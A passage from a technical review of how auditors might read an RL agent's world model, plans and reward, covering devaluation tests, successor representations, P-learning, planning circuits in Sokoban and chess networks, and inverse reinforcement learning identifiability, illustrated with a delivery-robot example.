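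Zhang also changed IRIS's activations along the directions the probes had identified. Larger changes altered the model's predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96, which Zhang takes as evidence that the model uses this information. I'd call that weak evidence, since a larger change in almost any direction would probably alter the predictions more. It would be more convincing if a change along the "ball position" direction moved the predicted ball to the expected place.

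Probes can also give good results on a bad model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a planner CartPole's exact state and added noise only to the predicted transitions. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, while the planner's reward fell as the noise increased. Neither study probed a reward predictor. Zhang's probes could recover the score in Breakout, but we can't infer from that what reward the model would predict for the next move.

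### Querying unfamiliar scenes

Auditors would like to invent situations and see how the predictor scores them, but false predictions by the world model could make those scores misleading. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a world model with 350 million parameters, largely following Dreamer 4's design, on 200 control tasks. It made three kinds of plausible but false prediction, mostly in situations that were rare in the training data.

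One kind of error occurs before the model predicts anything. Given a maze with an unfamiliar layout, the encoder and decoder might put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from the training data. A reward predictor using the same latent state could then be scoring the wrong maze. In the second kind, the predicted future hardly depends on the action, so an auditor who compares two actions may see no difference. The third kind is an impossible event partway through a rollout, such as a Pong ball jumping back into play after a point.

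Hansen and Wang also found three warning signs that need no labelled data. The simplest is how far a predicted latent state moves when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. The other two are how much a prediction shifts while the model generates it and how much it varies between random seeds. All three tracked the real error on about 9,000 test sequences. An auditor could calculate them for each query and give less weight to answers with high readings. However, Hansen and Wang compared them with errors in the whole rollout, not with errors in the predicted reward.

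### Changing the reward at bay L

Even an accurate reward predictor may have little influence on what the agent does. One way to test this is to change the reward and see whether the behaviour changes. Suppose the delivery robot has finished learning, so its Q-values are 9 for left, 7.2 for right and 10 for unloading at L. Then the reward for unloading at L falls from 10 to 0.

A planner that receives the new reward recalculates. Left is now worth 0.9 × 0 = 0 and right is still worth 7.2, so the planner goes right on its next trip.

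A Q-learner that always takes the action with the highest value has to make trips to learn about the change. Suppose its learning rate is 1, so each new estimate replaces the old one. On the first trip, the robot goes left, and the value of left stays at 0.9 × 10 = 9 because the value of unloading hasn't changed yet. Then it unloads, earns nothing, and sets the value of unloading to 0. On the second trip, it goes left again because 9 is still more than 7.2, the value of right. This move lowers the value of left to 0.9 × 0 = 0, so the robot goes right on the third trip. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would make nine trips left before switching.

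In a stricter version of the test, the robot stays away from the junction while it learns about the change. Staff carry it to L, where it unloads a few times without reward, and then put it back at S. The Q-learner has corrected its value for unloading but still values going left at 9, so it goes left. A planner that has learned the new reward goes right. An agent like Dreamer could do either, depending on how much its policy has trained in the world model since the reward predictor learned about the change.

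### Rats, people and the two-step task

Psychologists developed this test, called outcome devaluation, to find out whether animals act from habit. Daw, Niv and Dayan describe a typical experiment in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005). Hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food magazine to get a pellet. The experimenters make the pellets less attractive by feeding the rats beforehand or pairing the food with illness. They then let the rats press the lever again without delivering food, so the rats can't learn anything new about its value during the test.

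After moderate training, the rats pressed the lever much less once the food had lost its value, but after extensive training they kept pressing. Even after extensive training, rats that had two different actions for two different foods remained sensitive to the loss of value. There was some evidence that entering the food magazine, the action closest to the food, also remained sensitive to it.

Daw, Niv and Dayan explained this with two controllers, one that searches a tree of outcomes and one that stores values. The search uses experience more efficiently, so it is more accurate early on, but each step adds some error. Stored values need more experience to become fairly reliable, but using them takes little computation. In their account, the brain relies on whichever controller gives the less uncertain estimate of an action's value. A long-practised lever press therefore becomes a habit,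 while the magazine entry, which needs less search, does not.

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) devised a version for people, called the two-step task, in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*. Each of 17 participants completed about 200 trials. In each trial, they first chose between two symbols. Each symbol usually led to its own second screen, but 30% of the time it led to the other symbol's screen. On the second screen they made another choice, which might pay money. The odds of a payout drifted slowly over the session.

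The informative trials are those with an unusual transition. Suppose someone picks symbol A, lands on the screen that usually follows B, and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to pick A again, because A came before a win. A model-based learner becomes more likely to pick B, because B is more likely to lead back to that screen. The participants' choices showed both patterns. In a model that combined the two strategies, the median weight was 61% on model-free values and 39% on model-based ones.

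*CogBench* (2024), a set of psychology experiments for language models, includes the two-step task. The paper notes that model-free and model-based players earn the same on average in its version, so total winnings can't show which strategy a player uses. It therefore measures how the effect of a win on the player's next choice depends on whether the transition was common or rare.

### The successor representation

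Passing the devaluation test doesn't prove that an agent plans. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review, points out that the early experiments changed only the reward, and that an agent with a successor representation would also adapt to that. For each action, this kind of agent stores how often it expects to reach each later outcome under its current policy, with later visits discounted. It multiplies these numbers by the rewards to get Q-values:

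Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, x) × R(x)

M(s, a, x) is the expected discounted number of visits to outcome x. For turning left at the junction, M is 0.9 for unloading at L and 0 for unloading at R, so the Q-value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the robot learns that unloading at L now earns 0, it can immediately update the Q-value to 0.9 × 0 = 0 without simulating the trip.

A robot using the successor representation would not adapt as easily to a new route. Suppose the left path goes through door A to bay L, and the right path goes through door B to bay R. The rewards are still 10 and 8, but staff swap the corridors behind the doors. The robot learns about the swap by starting at each door, without returning to S. A planner can combine what it learned about the corridors with the paths it already knew from S, so it now goes right to reach bay L. The successor representation at S still links left with bay L, so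 the robot using it goes left and ends up at bay R.

| What the agent uses at S | Adapts to a new reward learned at the bay? | Adapts to a new route learned at the doors? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-values | No | No |
| Successor representation | Yes | No |
| Planning with an updated model | Yes | Yes |

In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested how people adjust when rewards or transitions change. The participants adjusted to both changes, but more readily to new rewards, which suggests that people combine planning with something like a successor representation.

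A successor representation is convenient for an auditor because the rewards are separate from the visit counts, and changing the rewards changes the agent's choices at once. But the visit counts assume the old policy. If a new reward makes a different action best further along the route, the Q-values at S will be wrong until the agent learns new counts.

### Testing artificial agents

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, turned the devaluation test into a test for learning algorithms. LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation. The environment has two goals at opposite ends, T1 and T2. At first T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2, and the agent trains until it has learned to head for T1 from almost everywhere. Then T1's reward drops to 1. The agent trains only in a small zone around T1 that it cannot leave, so it sees the new reward but gets no fresh experience of the rest of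 the environment. Finally it starts near the middle, and the researchers measure how much more training it needs before it reliably heads for T2.

The score, LoCA regret, adds up the training steps after that point, weighted by the share of test runs in which the agent fails to reach T2. On a small grid, Q-learning scored about 39,500, while a planner that recalculated all its values at every step scored 0, the ideal. A planner that updated only the value of its current state scored about 1,700. Models that predicted several steps at once did much worse, scoring about 24,900 for two steps and 34,800 for five, because their predictions depend on how the agent was behaving when it learned them.

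Van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero on Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. With its best settings, MuZero's regret was 2,240 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), a model-free method related to Q-learning. So MuZero carried over some of what it had learned about the new reward, but it still needed extra training on a very simple task. They also tried PlaNet, a forerunner of Dreamer that plans at decision time, but it couldn't solve the original task, so it received no score.

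Wan and colleagues made the test stricter. An agent passes only if it performs almost optimally wherever it starts, while its training is still confined to the zone around T1. They compared three simple planners that had done equally well on a grid before the change. The only one that passed kept updating the values of states chosen at random from the whole grid. Another had the same kind of model but updated only the value of its current state, so values outside the zone never changed. When tested, it mostly moved back and forth and usually earned nothing. Sarsa(λ) did better by continuing to T1 and collecting the reduced reward of 1.

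PlaNet and DreamerV2 both failed the stricter test, on the two-jointed arm, and the maps of predicted reward help explain why. Both methods train their models on stored experience. When DreamerV2 kept all of it, the old rewards of 4 for T1 remained in the data and the predictor rated T1 too highly. When Wan and colleagues cleared the store at the moment of the change, the predictor learned the new reward at T1 but became inaccurate everywhere else.

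Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, avoided this problem by deleting the oldest experience from similar states when new experience arrived and keeping the rest. Both PlaNet and DreamerV2 then adapted and came close to the best possible return. DreamerV2's predicted reward at T1 fell to about 1, the correct value, whereas with a large ordinary store of experience it had stayed at about 2.5.

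Reading the predicted reward explains this failure. That 2.5 is higher than the 2 available at T2, so an agent optimising the predicted reward would still prefer T1. The successful runs show that the predictor influences DreamerV2's policy if training continues. However, the experiments used only small tasks and agents older than DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4. Reaching a goal with the arm took about 25 actions, and only the reward changed.

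### When the predictor and the policy disagree

Suppose an auditor finds that the robot's predictor assigns a reward of 0 to unloading at L, but the robot keeps going there. The predictor may be correct while the policy is out of date. If so, the auditor can use the predicted reward to judge what further training would encourage, but the policy's action probabilities are a better guide to what the robot will do tomorrow.

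Planning at decision time only reduces this problem, because agents like MuZero use learned values where the search stops. A one-move search scores left by adding the reward for the move, which is 0, to the discounted value of being at L. If the learned value of L is still 10, left scores 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the robot goes left, although the predictor correctly gives 0 for unloading. A two-move search includes the unloading step and scores left at 0. The auditor therefore needs to know how far the agent searches, and should check the values at the end of the search as well as the predicted rewards along the way.

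An auditor can check whether the agent chooses the action with the highest total reward according to its own reward predictor. To do this, the auditor runs several actions through the world model, follows each one to the end of the task if possible, and adds up the predicted rewards. If the agent prefers an action with a lower total, the policy or the values may be out of date, or the model may be wrong about the alternatives. The results from He and colleagues make the last explanation quite likely when the agent rarely takes the alternative actions, so the auditor should try the same actions in a real simulator if there is one.

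The auditor can also run a small revaluation test by overriding the predictor's output. With MuZero or TD-MPC2, the auditor can set the predicted reward for unloading at L to 0 and run the search again to see how much that prediction affects the next action. With Dreamer, the auditor would have to edit the predictor in a copy of the agent and train the copy further, so the result would describe the retrained copy and not the robot already working in the warehouse.

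## Do model-free agents learn hidden models and plans?

A model-free agent has no separate world model for an auditor to query, but it may still have learned how the world works, with that information spread across its Q-values or network weights. An auditor who could extract it could find out where the delivery robot predicts a left turn will lead, or what it will do three moves from now. Theorists have proved that extracting this information is impossible for some agents and possible for others, and experimenters have found working plans inside a few game-playing networks.

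### Why Q-values can be ambiguous

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) describes a small problem in which Q-values don't reveal the future the agent expects. The agent starts at state s₀ and moves up to s₁ or down to s₂, earning nothing either way. At s₁, moving up earns 2 and moving down earns 1. At s₂, moving down earns 2 and moving up earns 1. There is no discounting, so after training both actions at s₀ have a Q-value of 2. These values are the same whether the agent is heading for the reward at the top or the one at the bottom.

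Yau and colleagues conclude that, when a problem has more than one optimal policy, no method can reliably use a trained agent's Q-values to recover the future it expects. An auditor with a simulator could run the agent and see what happens, but this may differ from what the agent learned to expect.

Their remedy is to record the expectations during training, in what they call a belief map. The map, H, holds the same kind of discounted visit counts as a successor representation. Each time Q-learning updates a Q-value, a matching rule updates the map:

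H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α × [1(s, a) + γ × H(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

1(s, a) is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. The rule has the same form as the Q-learning update, but it counts visits instead of adding up rewards.

After the delivery robot's second trip left, with a learning rate of 0.5, its Q-value for "left" was 2.25. Its belief map for "left" would then hold 0.75 for turning left at S and 0.225 for unloading at L. Multiplying these by their rewards, 0 and 10, and adding the results also gives 2.25. Yau and colleagues prove that the Q-value and this sum match exactly after every update if the Q-table and belief map both start at zero, because each update changes the two by the same amount.

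A belief map is updated in step with the Q-values, so it also captures their mistakes. For example, Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of recorded play, and it stopped drawing cards too early because, as its belief map showed, it overestimated the chance of going bust on the next card. In a taxi game, the maps for the two best actions showed two equally good routes, which the Q-values could not have shown.

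The main drawback is that the developer has to build the maps while the agent trains, so someone who receives a finished robot can't add them. The maps are also large. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, each of the 4,000 Q-values needs a map with 4,000 entries, or 16 million numbers in total. A neural network can approximate the maps, but the guarantee no longer holds because networks start from random weights rather than zero.

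### Working out transitions from an agent's choices

An agent that can pursue many different goals reveals more than one trained for a single task. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that receive a goal as an input, such as "reach bay L, return to the junction, then reach bay R". The number of steps in a goal is its depth. They prove that if an agent is competent at all goals up to depth n, its choices determine each transition probability P with an error of at most

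√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

δ is the agent's failure rate, which means that its chance of achieving any of these goals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For a probability of 0.5, a depth of 51 and no failures, the error is at most √(0.5 / 50) = 0.1. If the failure rate were 0.5, the limit would rise only to 0.14. Rare events are harder to pin down. For a true probability of 0.01, the error can be as large as 0.02, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.03.

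The auditor finds the probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose the wet floor sends the robot to the wrong bay, R, on one left turn in ten. The auditor asks for 50 left turns, and the robot's first action must signal whether it is aiming for at most k of them to end at R or for more than k. A competent robot will choose "more than k" when k is 2 and "at most k" when k is 10. It will switch when k is about 5, and 5 divided by 50 gives the probability of a slip, 0.1. The auditor only needs to see the robot's choices, so the method would work even if the developer kept the network's weights secret.

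Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes are an exception. To reach L on the next step, the robot has to know that left is more likely to get there than right, but it would make the same choice whether the slip rate was 10% or 30%. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy can be optimal and still put no limits on the transition probabilities.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which one it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent never fails completely at any goal of the given depth, which is a strong assumption for a real agent. Richens and colleagues tested agents that didn't meet this last condition, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals of every depth tested. The recovered probabilities still had a low average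 error, which fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and to environments that the agent can't fully observe. For this extension, the failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that flips a coin between two alternatives succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, yet its choices reveal nothing about the environment.

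Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't choose at random. The auditor could ask the robot either to slip on its next left turn or to make m left turns in a row without slipping. With a slip rate of 0.1, a perfect robot would choose the clean run when m is 21, because its probability is 0.109, and the slip when m is 22, because the probability of a clean run falls to 0.098. From this switch alone, the auditor can infer that the slip rate is between about 0.100 and 0.103.

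The extension to partial observability is weaker than it sounds. It covers even a robot with no working sensors, because the goals refer to the true state of the world, and the robot can achieve one without ever knowing it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the robot observes, the robot could be optimal without knowing the underlying transitions.

The either-or goals are also close to direct questions about probabilities, so it is not very surprising that an agent must know the probabilities to do well at them. In Cifuentes's proof for partly observed environments, the agent can even move at random after its first action. Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but does not show that the agent uses the model to plan.

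### Inverting the Bellman equation

An auditor who can read the Q-values doesn't need unusual goals. Q-learning uses the Bellman equation to learn Q-values from rewards and observed transitions. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) instead uses it to estimate the transitions from the Q-values, the policy and the rewards. The method, P-learning, starts with a guess at the transitions, computes what the Q-values would be if the guess were right, and adjusts the guess to bring them closer to the agent's actual Q-values.

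For the robot on a dry floor, this takes one step. Turning left is worth 9 and the move earns 0, so the next state must be worth 9 / 0.9 = 10. Only bay L is worth 10, so left leads to L. If both bays were worth 10, the auditor could not tell which one left leads to, as in Yau and colleagues' example.

Random transitions are harder to infer, because different probabilities can produce the same Q-value. On the wet floor, left is worth 8.82, so the next state must be worth 9.8 on average. The true explanation, a 90% chance of L and a 10% chance of R, gives that average. But since S is worth 8.82, so does an 83% chance of L and a 17% chance that the wheels spin and the robot stays at S. Suppose the robot also has Q-values for a second goal, which gives a reward of 10 for unloading at R and nothing otherwise. For that goal, left is worth 0.9 under the first explanation and about 1.4 under the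 second, so the auditor can tell which is right.

Letcher and colleagues work out how many goals are enough in general:

- If every action has one certain result and the number of states is finite, a single goal is enough for almost every possible reward function. The exceptions are those that create ties.
- If actions can have random results, the general guarantee requires at least as many goals as there are states.
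- If each action can lead to only N states and the auditor knows which ones, N − 1 goals are enough. The robot's left turn could end at L, R or S, so it needed two.

For continuous environments, such as a moving arm, the guarantees mostly depend on the goals covering enough of the space. Letcher and colleagues also prove that other kinds of variety can't always replace variety in the goals. In some environments with a single reward function, even the Q-values for every possible policy and discount factor would not determine the transitions.

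These results are compatible with the impossibility result from Yau and colleagues. With only one reward function, several transition models can be consistent with the same values, as with the value-equivalent models discussed earlier. This ambiguity is common in practice. In a maze where only the exit gives a reward, for example, all positions at the same distance from the exit have the same value. Adding a little random noise to the reward breaks these ties, and each additional goal rules out more of the wrong models.

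Near-ties can still cause problems because real Q-values contain errors. If unloading gave a reward of 10 at L and 10.02 at R, the Q-values of moves leading to the two bays would differ by only 0.018. Letcher and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an error of half the gap, here 0.009, is enough to make any method fail. An auditor would therefore want Q-values for several quite different goals, even where theory requires only one.

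### How well P-learning works

Letcher and colleagues tested the method on FourRooms, a grid of 68 cells divided into four rooms. They extracted a world model from each agent, trained a new policy entirely inside that model, and tested the policy in the real environment on goals the agent had never trained on.

| Version of FourRooms | Training goals | Score of the new policy on unseen goals |
|---|---|---|
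| Deterministic | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy (half of all moves veer to one side) | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting (four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room) | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

The teleporting version needed far fewer goals than the 68 that the theory requires. The researchers gave the method some help in the other two versions. In the deterministic version, they added noise to the reward to prevent ties, and in the windy version, they built into the method the constraint that a move could only end in the same cell or a neighbouring one.

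They also trained agents on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, using just four target positions for its fingertip. The agents' Q-values were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was 0.00012. Policies trained inside the model came close to optimal on three new tasks, including reaching a particular joint velocity, which no training goal had rewarded. They then tested 42 network designs of different sizes, and designs with higher-scoring agents almost always yielded more accurate models.

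It's less clear that the extracted model is always the agent's own. In Mountain Car, Letcher and colleagues trained one agent to reach certain positions and another to reach certain velocities. The two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. The researchers interpret this as a sign that agents with different objectives can learn similar models. But they extracted both models with P-learning, which may also have introduced the same errors into each. An auditor who found a mistake in an extracted model would have to check whether it came from the agent or from the extraction.

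Letcher and colleagues have not tested P-learning on very large or partially observable environments. P-learning also requires Q-values, so it would not work on a language model trained with GRPO, because such a model has only a policy.

### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

A transition model describes what would happen after any action, whereas a plan is a particular sequence of actions the agent is considering. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve.

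The agent is a recurrent network called a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). Its memory has the same grid layout as the board, and it runs its layers three times before each move. It learned from reward alone, without a world model or a search procedure. Such agents solve more levels when given extra time before the first move, which had led earlier researchers to suspect that the agents plan.

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, from the network's memory at each square, whether and from which direction the agent will next step onto the square, and whether and in which direction it will next push a box off it. These probes did much better than similar ones that were given only the board, so the network had already computed much of what the agent was going to do. The predictions for all the squares together formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

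As the network ran, it extended the routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers, the probes' predictions of its later moves became steadily more accurate. The agent developed this ability to improve its plans early in training, around the time it began to solve more levels when given extra time.

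Probes can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the agent's plans. They designed levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally chose the short one. They added the probe's "never" pattern to the agent's memory along the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. In 200 levels the agent had to choose a route for itself, and in another 200 it had to choose one for a box.

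| Edited layer | Agent took the long route | Agent pushed the box along the long route |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 94.6% | 56.2% |
| Layer 2 | 90.1% | 72.7% |
| Layer 3 | 98.8% | 80.6% |
| Layer 3, random patterns of similar size | 27.8% | 4.1% |

This is much stronger evidence than the probes alone. The edits pushed the agent towards a worse route, but it still solved the level that way, so they had not simply damaged its play. Disturbing the memory with random patterns also changed the agent's route, but much less reliably.

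Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed another DRC agent and found that an auditor can read its plan without probes. Each layer's memory consists of 32 grids, called channels, and many of these, the path channels, stand for a direction. A high number at a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%.

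Taufeeque and colleagues also traced how the network builds its plans. Some of its weights copy a "right" signal from one square to the next square on the right, which is where a push to the right would take the box. Other weights produce negative values at walls, which spread back along the route and cancel it. The researchers regard these weights as parts of a transition model, which the agent learned although its training did not require it to predict the next state. They found the same mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

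Sokoban and the DRC may be unusually favourable to this kind of research, because a plan maps easily onto a memory shaped like the board. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network playing Sokoban and in a DRC playing a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

### Look-ahead that doesn't decide the move

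The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They copied activations for one square at a time from a slightly altered position into the original one and measured how much this changed the network's preference for the best move. In puzzles, the squares where later moves would land had an unusually large effect. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), Cruz found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though this varies a lot between positions.

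Leela is weaker evidence than the Sokoban agents about what model-free training produces. Its network can play without search, but it learned to imitate the results of a tree search that used the exact rules of chess, so its training involved a model.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) shows that an auditor can find a correct plan in a network and still wrongly predict its move. Sandmann and colleagues converted the activations at each layer of the chess network into a choice of move. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the activations at a middle layer gave the winning move but the final output was a different move. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had described was working normally in these puzzles, but the last layers overrode it, usually replacing a sacrifice or another forcing move with a quiet one.

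Sandmann and colleagues then adjusted the activations near the end of the network to reduce its preference for safe play, and the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The adjustment also made it fail some other puzzles it had been solving. In 97% of the 8,648 puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move it chose. An auditor who read either the look-ahead or the values would have expected the winning move, so neither can replace checking the policy's output.

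### Why the reward is still missing

A plan shows what an agent is going to do, but people often have to infer why. Anyone who knows Sokoban can see that a route from a box to a target helps solve the puzzle. But a plan that takes the delivery robot to bay L doesn't show whether the reward is for unloading there, for avoiding bay R, or for something the robot passes on the way.

Taufeeque and colleagues think the activations in the path channels work somewhat like Q-values, since the network uses them to choose between routes. The training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, but these activations don't reflect the length of a route. The agent still tends to take short routes, because a short route connects the box to the target sooner and then suppresses competing routes. An auditor who treated the activations as the agent's values would wrongly predict that it doesn't favor short routes.

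The two ways of extracting transitions don't reveal a reward either, because Richens and colleagues' method requires the auditor to set the goals, and P-learning requires the reward function for each goal. A wrong assumption about the reward can produce a wrong model that fits the Q-values perfectly. If the auditor mistakenly believes that turning left earns 1.8, the robot's Q-value of 9 leaves 7.2 for what follows. That is exactly the discounted value of bay R (0.9 × 8), so the auditor would conclude that left leads to bay R.

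If the auditor already knows the transitions, perhaps from a simulator, the same equation gives the reward. Left leads to L, which is worth 10, so the reward must be 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. This calculation requires accurate Q-values, but many agents have only a policy, so the auditor has to infer their reward from behaviour.

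## Can the reward be worked out from what an agent does?

The subtraction that gave a reward of 0 for turning left works for any action, as long as the auditor has exact Q-values and knows where each action leads. It is the Bellman equation rearranged:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′)

For the delivery robot's right turn, it gives 7.2 − 0.9 × 8 = 0.

In practice, Q-values contain errors that can be larger than the reward. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step and uses a discount factor of 0.997, as DreamerV3 does. Each Q-value is then about 333. If the first Q-value in the formula is 1% too high and the others are right, the calculated reward is 4.3 instead of 1.

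If the agent has only a policy, the auditor has to use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Usually, many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

### Many rewards fit one policy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. If the robot always turns left, and the auditor assumes it is choosing the best action, all the auditor learns is that

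r(left) + 0.9 × r(unload at L) ≥ r(right) + 0.9 × r(unload at R)

The true rewards for unloading, 10 and 8, satisfy this, but so do the pairs 1 and 0, and 0 and −100. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the other policies by the widest margin. If turning earned nothing and the rewards for unloading had to lie between −10 and 10, that rule by itself would give 10 at L and −10 at R. The auditor would wrongly conclude that unloading at R earns a penalty.

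An agent that sometimes takes the worse action reveals more, because how often it does so depends on how much worse that action is. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that choose each action with probability proportional to exp(Q / λ), where λ sets how random they are. These agents also get a bonus for acting randomly, but the robot has only one action in each bay, so its Q-values at the junction stay the same. With λ at 1, the robot goes left with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1.8)), or about 0.86. An auditor who observes that frequency can calculate the gap of 1.8 between the two Q-values.

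The gap doesn't reveal the Q-values themselves. Cao and colleagues prove that the auditor can assign any value v to each state, and exactly one reward function will then produce both those values and the observed policy:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × Σ T(s, a, s′) × v(s′)

The first term measures how far the action falls short of the state's value. Once the auditor has picked the values, the rest is the same subtraction as before. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find, but the policy gives only n × (k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves one free number per state. The robot has four rewards (for turning left, turning right and unloading in each bay) and one informative probability, so three numbers are free, one each for S, L and R.

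If the auditor sets all three values to 0, the formula gives rewards of −0.15 for turning left, −1.95 for turning right and 0 for unloading anywhere. A robot trained on those rewards would behave exactly like the real one, even though it would get no reward for deliveries. Cao and colleagues point out that maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a popular family of methods, implicitly makes a similar choice. It treats every state as having the same value, as if the agent cared only about immediate reward.

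### Potential shaping and the swapped corridors

Potential shaping is a systematic way to change a reward without changing the best policy. It gives each state a number, its potential Φ, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose bay L has a potential of 10 and everything else has a potential of 0. Turning left now earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and unloading at L earns 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. The rewards on the way to R stay at 0 and 8. The robot now earns its reward for arriving at L instead of unloading there, but turning left is still worth 9 and turning right 7.2.

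Potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged because the potentials cancel. The robot gains a state's discounted potential when it enters and loses the same amount when it leaves. Only the starting state's potential remains, and that is the same for every route. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that this holds in every environment. They also proved that no other change, except multiplying the reward by a positive number, is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

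Designers sometimes shape rewards to speed up learning. With a learning rate of 0.5, the Q-learning robot needed three trips to raise its estimate for "left" to 4.5, but with the shaped reward it would need only one.

An auditor who inferred the shaped reward might think that unloading at L is pointless, but would still predict the right turn at the junction. That changes if staff swap the corridors, so that left leads to R and right leads to L. Right is now truly better, at 9 against 7.2. Suppose the auditor has stored the shaped reward as a table of states and actions, which still lists 9 for turning left at S:

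| Action at S after the swap | Value under the true reward | Value under the stored shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left, to bay R | 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | 9 + 0.9 × 8 = 16.2 |
| Right, to bay L | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 |

Using the stored reward to train a new robot for the altered building would produce one that goes the wrong way, because the original layout had become part of the reward.

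Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this problem in general and propose inferring a reward that depends only on the state. For the robot, this means assuming that turning left or right makes no difference in itself. The observed gap of 1.8 must then come from the bays, so the reward at L is 1.8 / 0.9 = 2 higher than at R, which is correct both before and after the swap. Fu and colleagues prove that a state-only reward inferred in one environment gives the best policy under any other transitions if the true reward also depends only on the state and the original transitions meet a technical condition.

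Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) trains a network to distinguish an expert's steps from a learner's. The network has one part for the reward, which is restricted to depend only on the state, and another for shaping. Shaping can collect in the second part, which the auditor can then discard. In experiments, rewards learned this way still produced good behaviour after the environment's dynamics changed. Rewards learned without the restriction sometimes just encouraged the new agent to copy the expert's old actions. However, a state-only reward can't represent a penalty for an action, such as sounding the horn.

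### What each kind of evidence leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out how much different kinds of data reveal about a reward, assuming unlimited data and known transitions. It allows the reward to depend on the state, the action and the next state.

| What the auditor has | What remains unknown | Example |
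|---|---|---|
| Q-values | How an action's average reward divides among its possible results | Whether slipping to R on the wet floor costs anything |
| A policy with random lapses, like the exp(Q / λ) rule | The same, plus any potential shaping | Whether the robot earns its reward by arriving or by unloading |
| All the optimal actions in each state | Everything except which actions are best | Whether L is better than R by 2 or by 2,000 |
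| Noisy comparisons between pieces of behaviour of any length | Only the rewards for impossible transitions | The reward for turning left on a dry floor and ending up at R |

The first row describes a limit of the subtraction method. On the wet floor, a left turn takes the robot to L nine times in ten and to R one time in ten. The turn might earn 0 either way, or it might earn 1 for reaching L and −9 for slipping to R. Both rewards average 0, so the Q-values are identical. This ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action.

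Comparisons reveal the most about the reward, which is a theoretical argument for reward models. But this result assumes that judges make errors exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, and that they can compare segments of any length, including a single step with no step at all. Ordinary comparisons, between segments of equal length, would still leave a constant in the reward undetermined.

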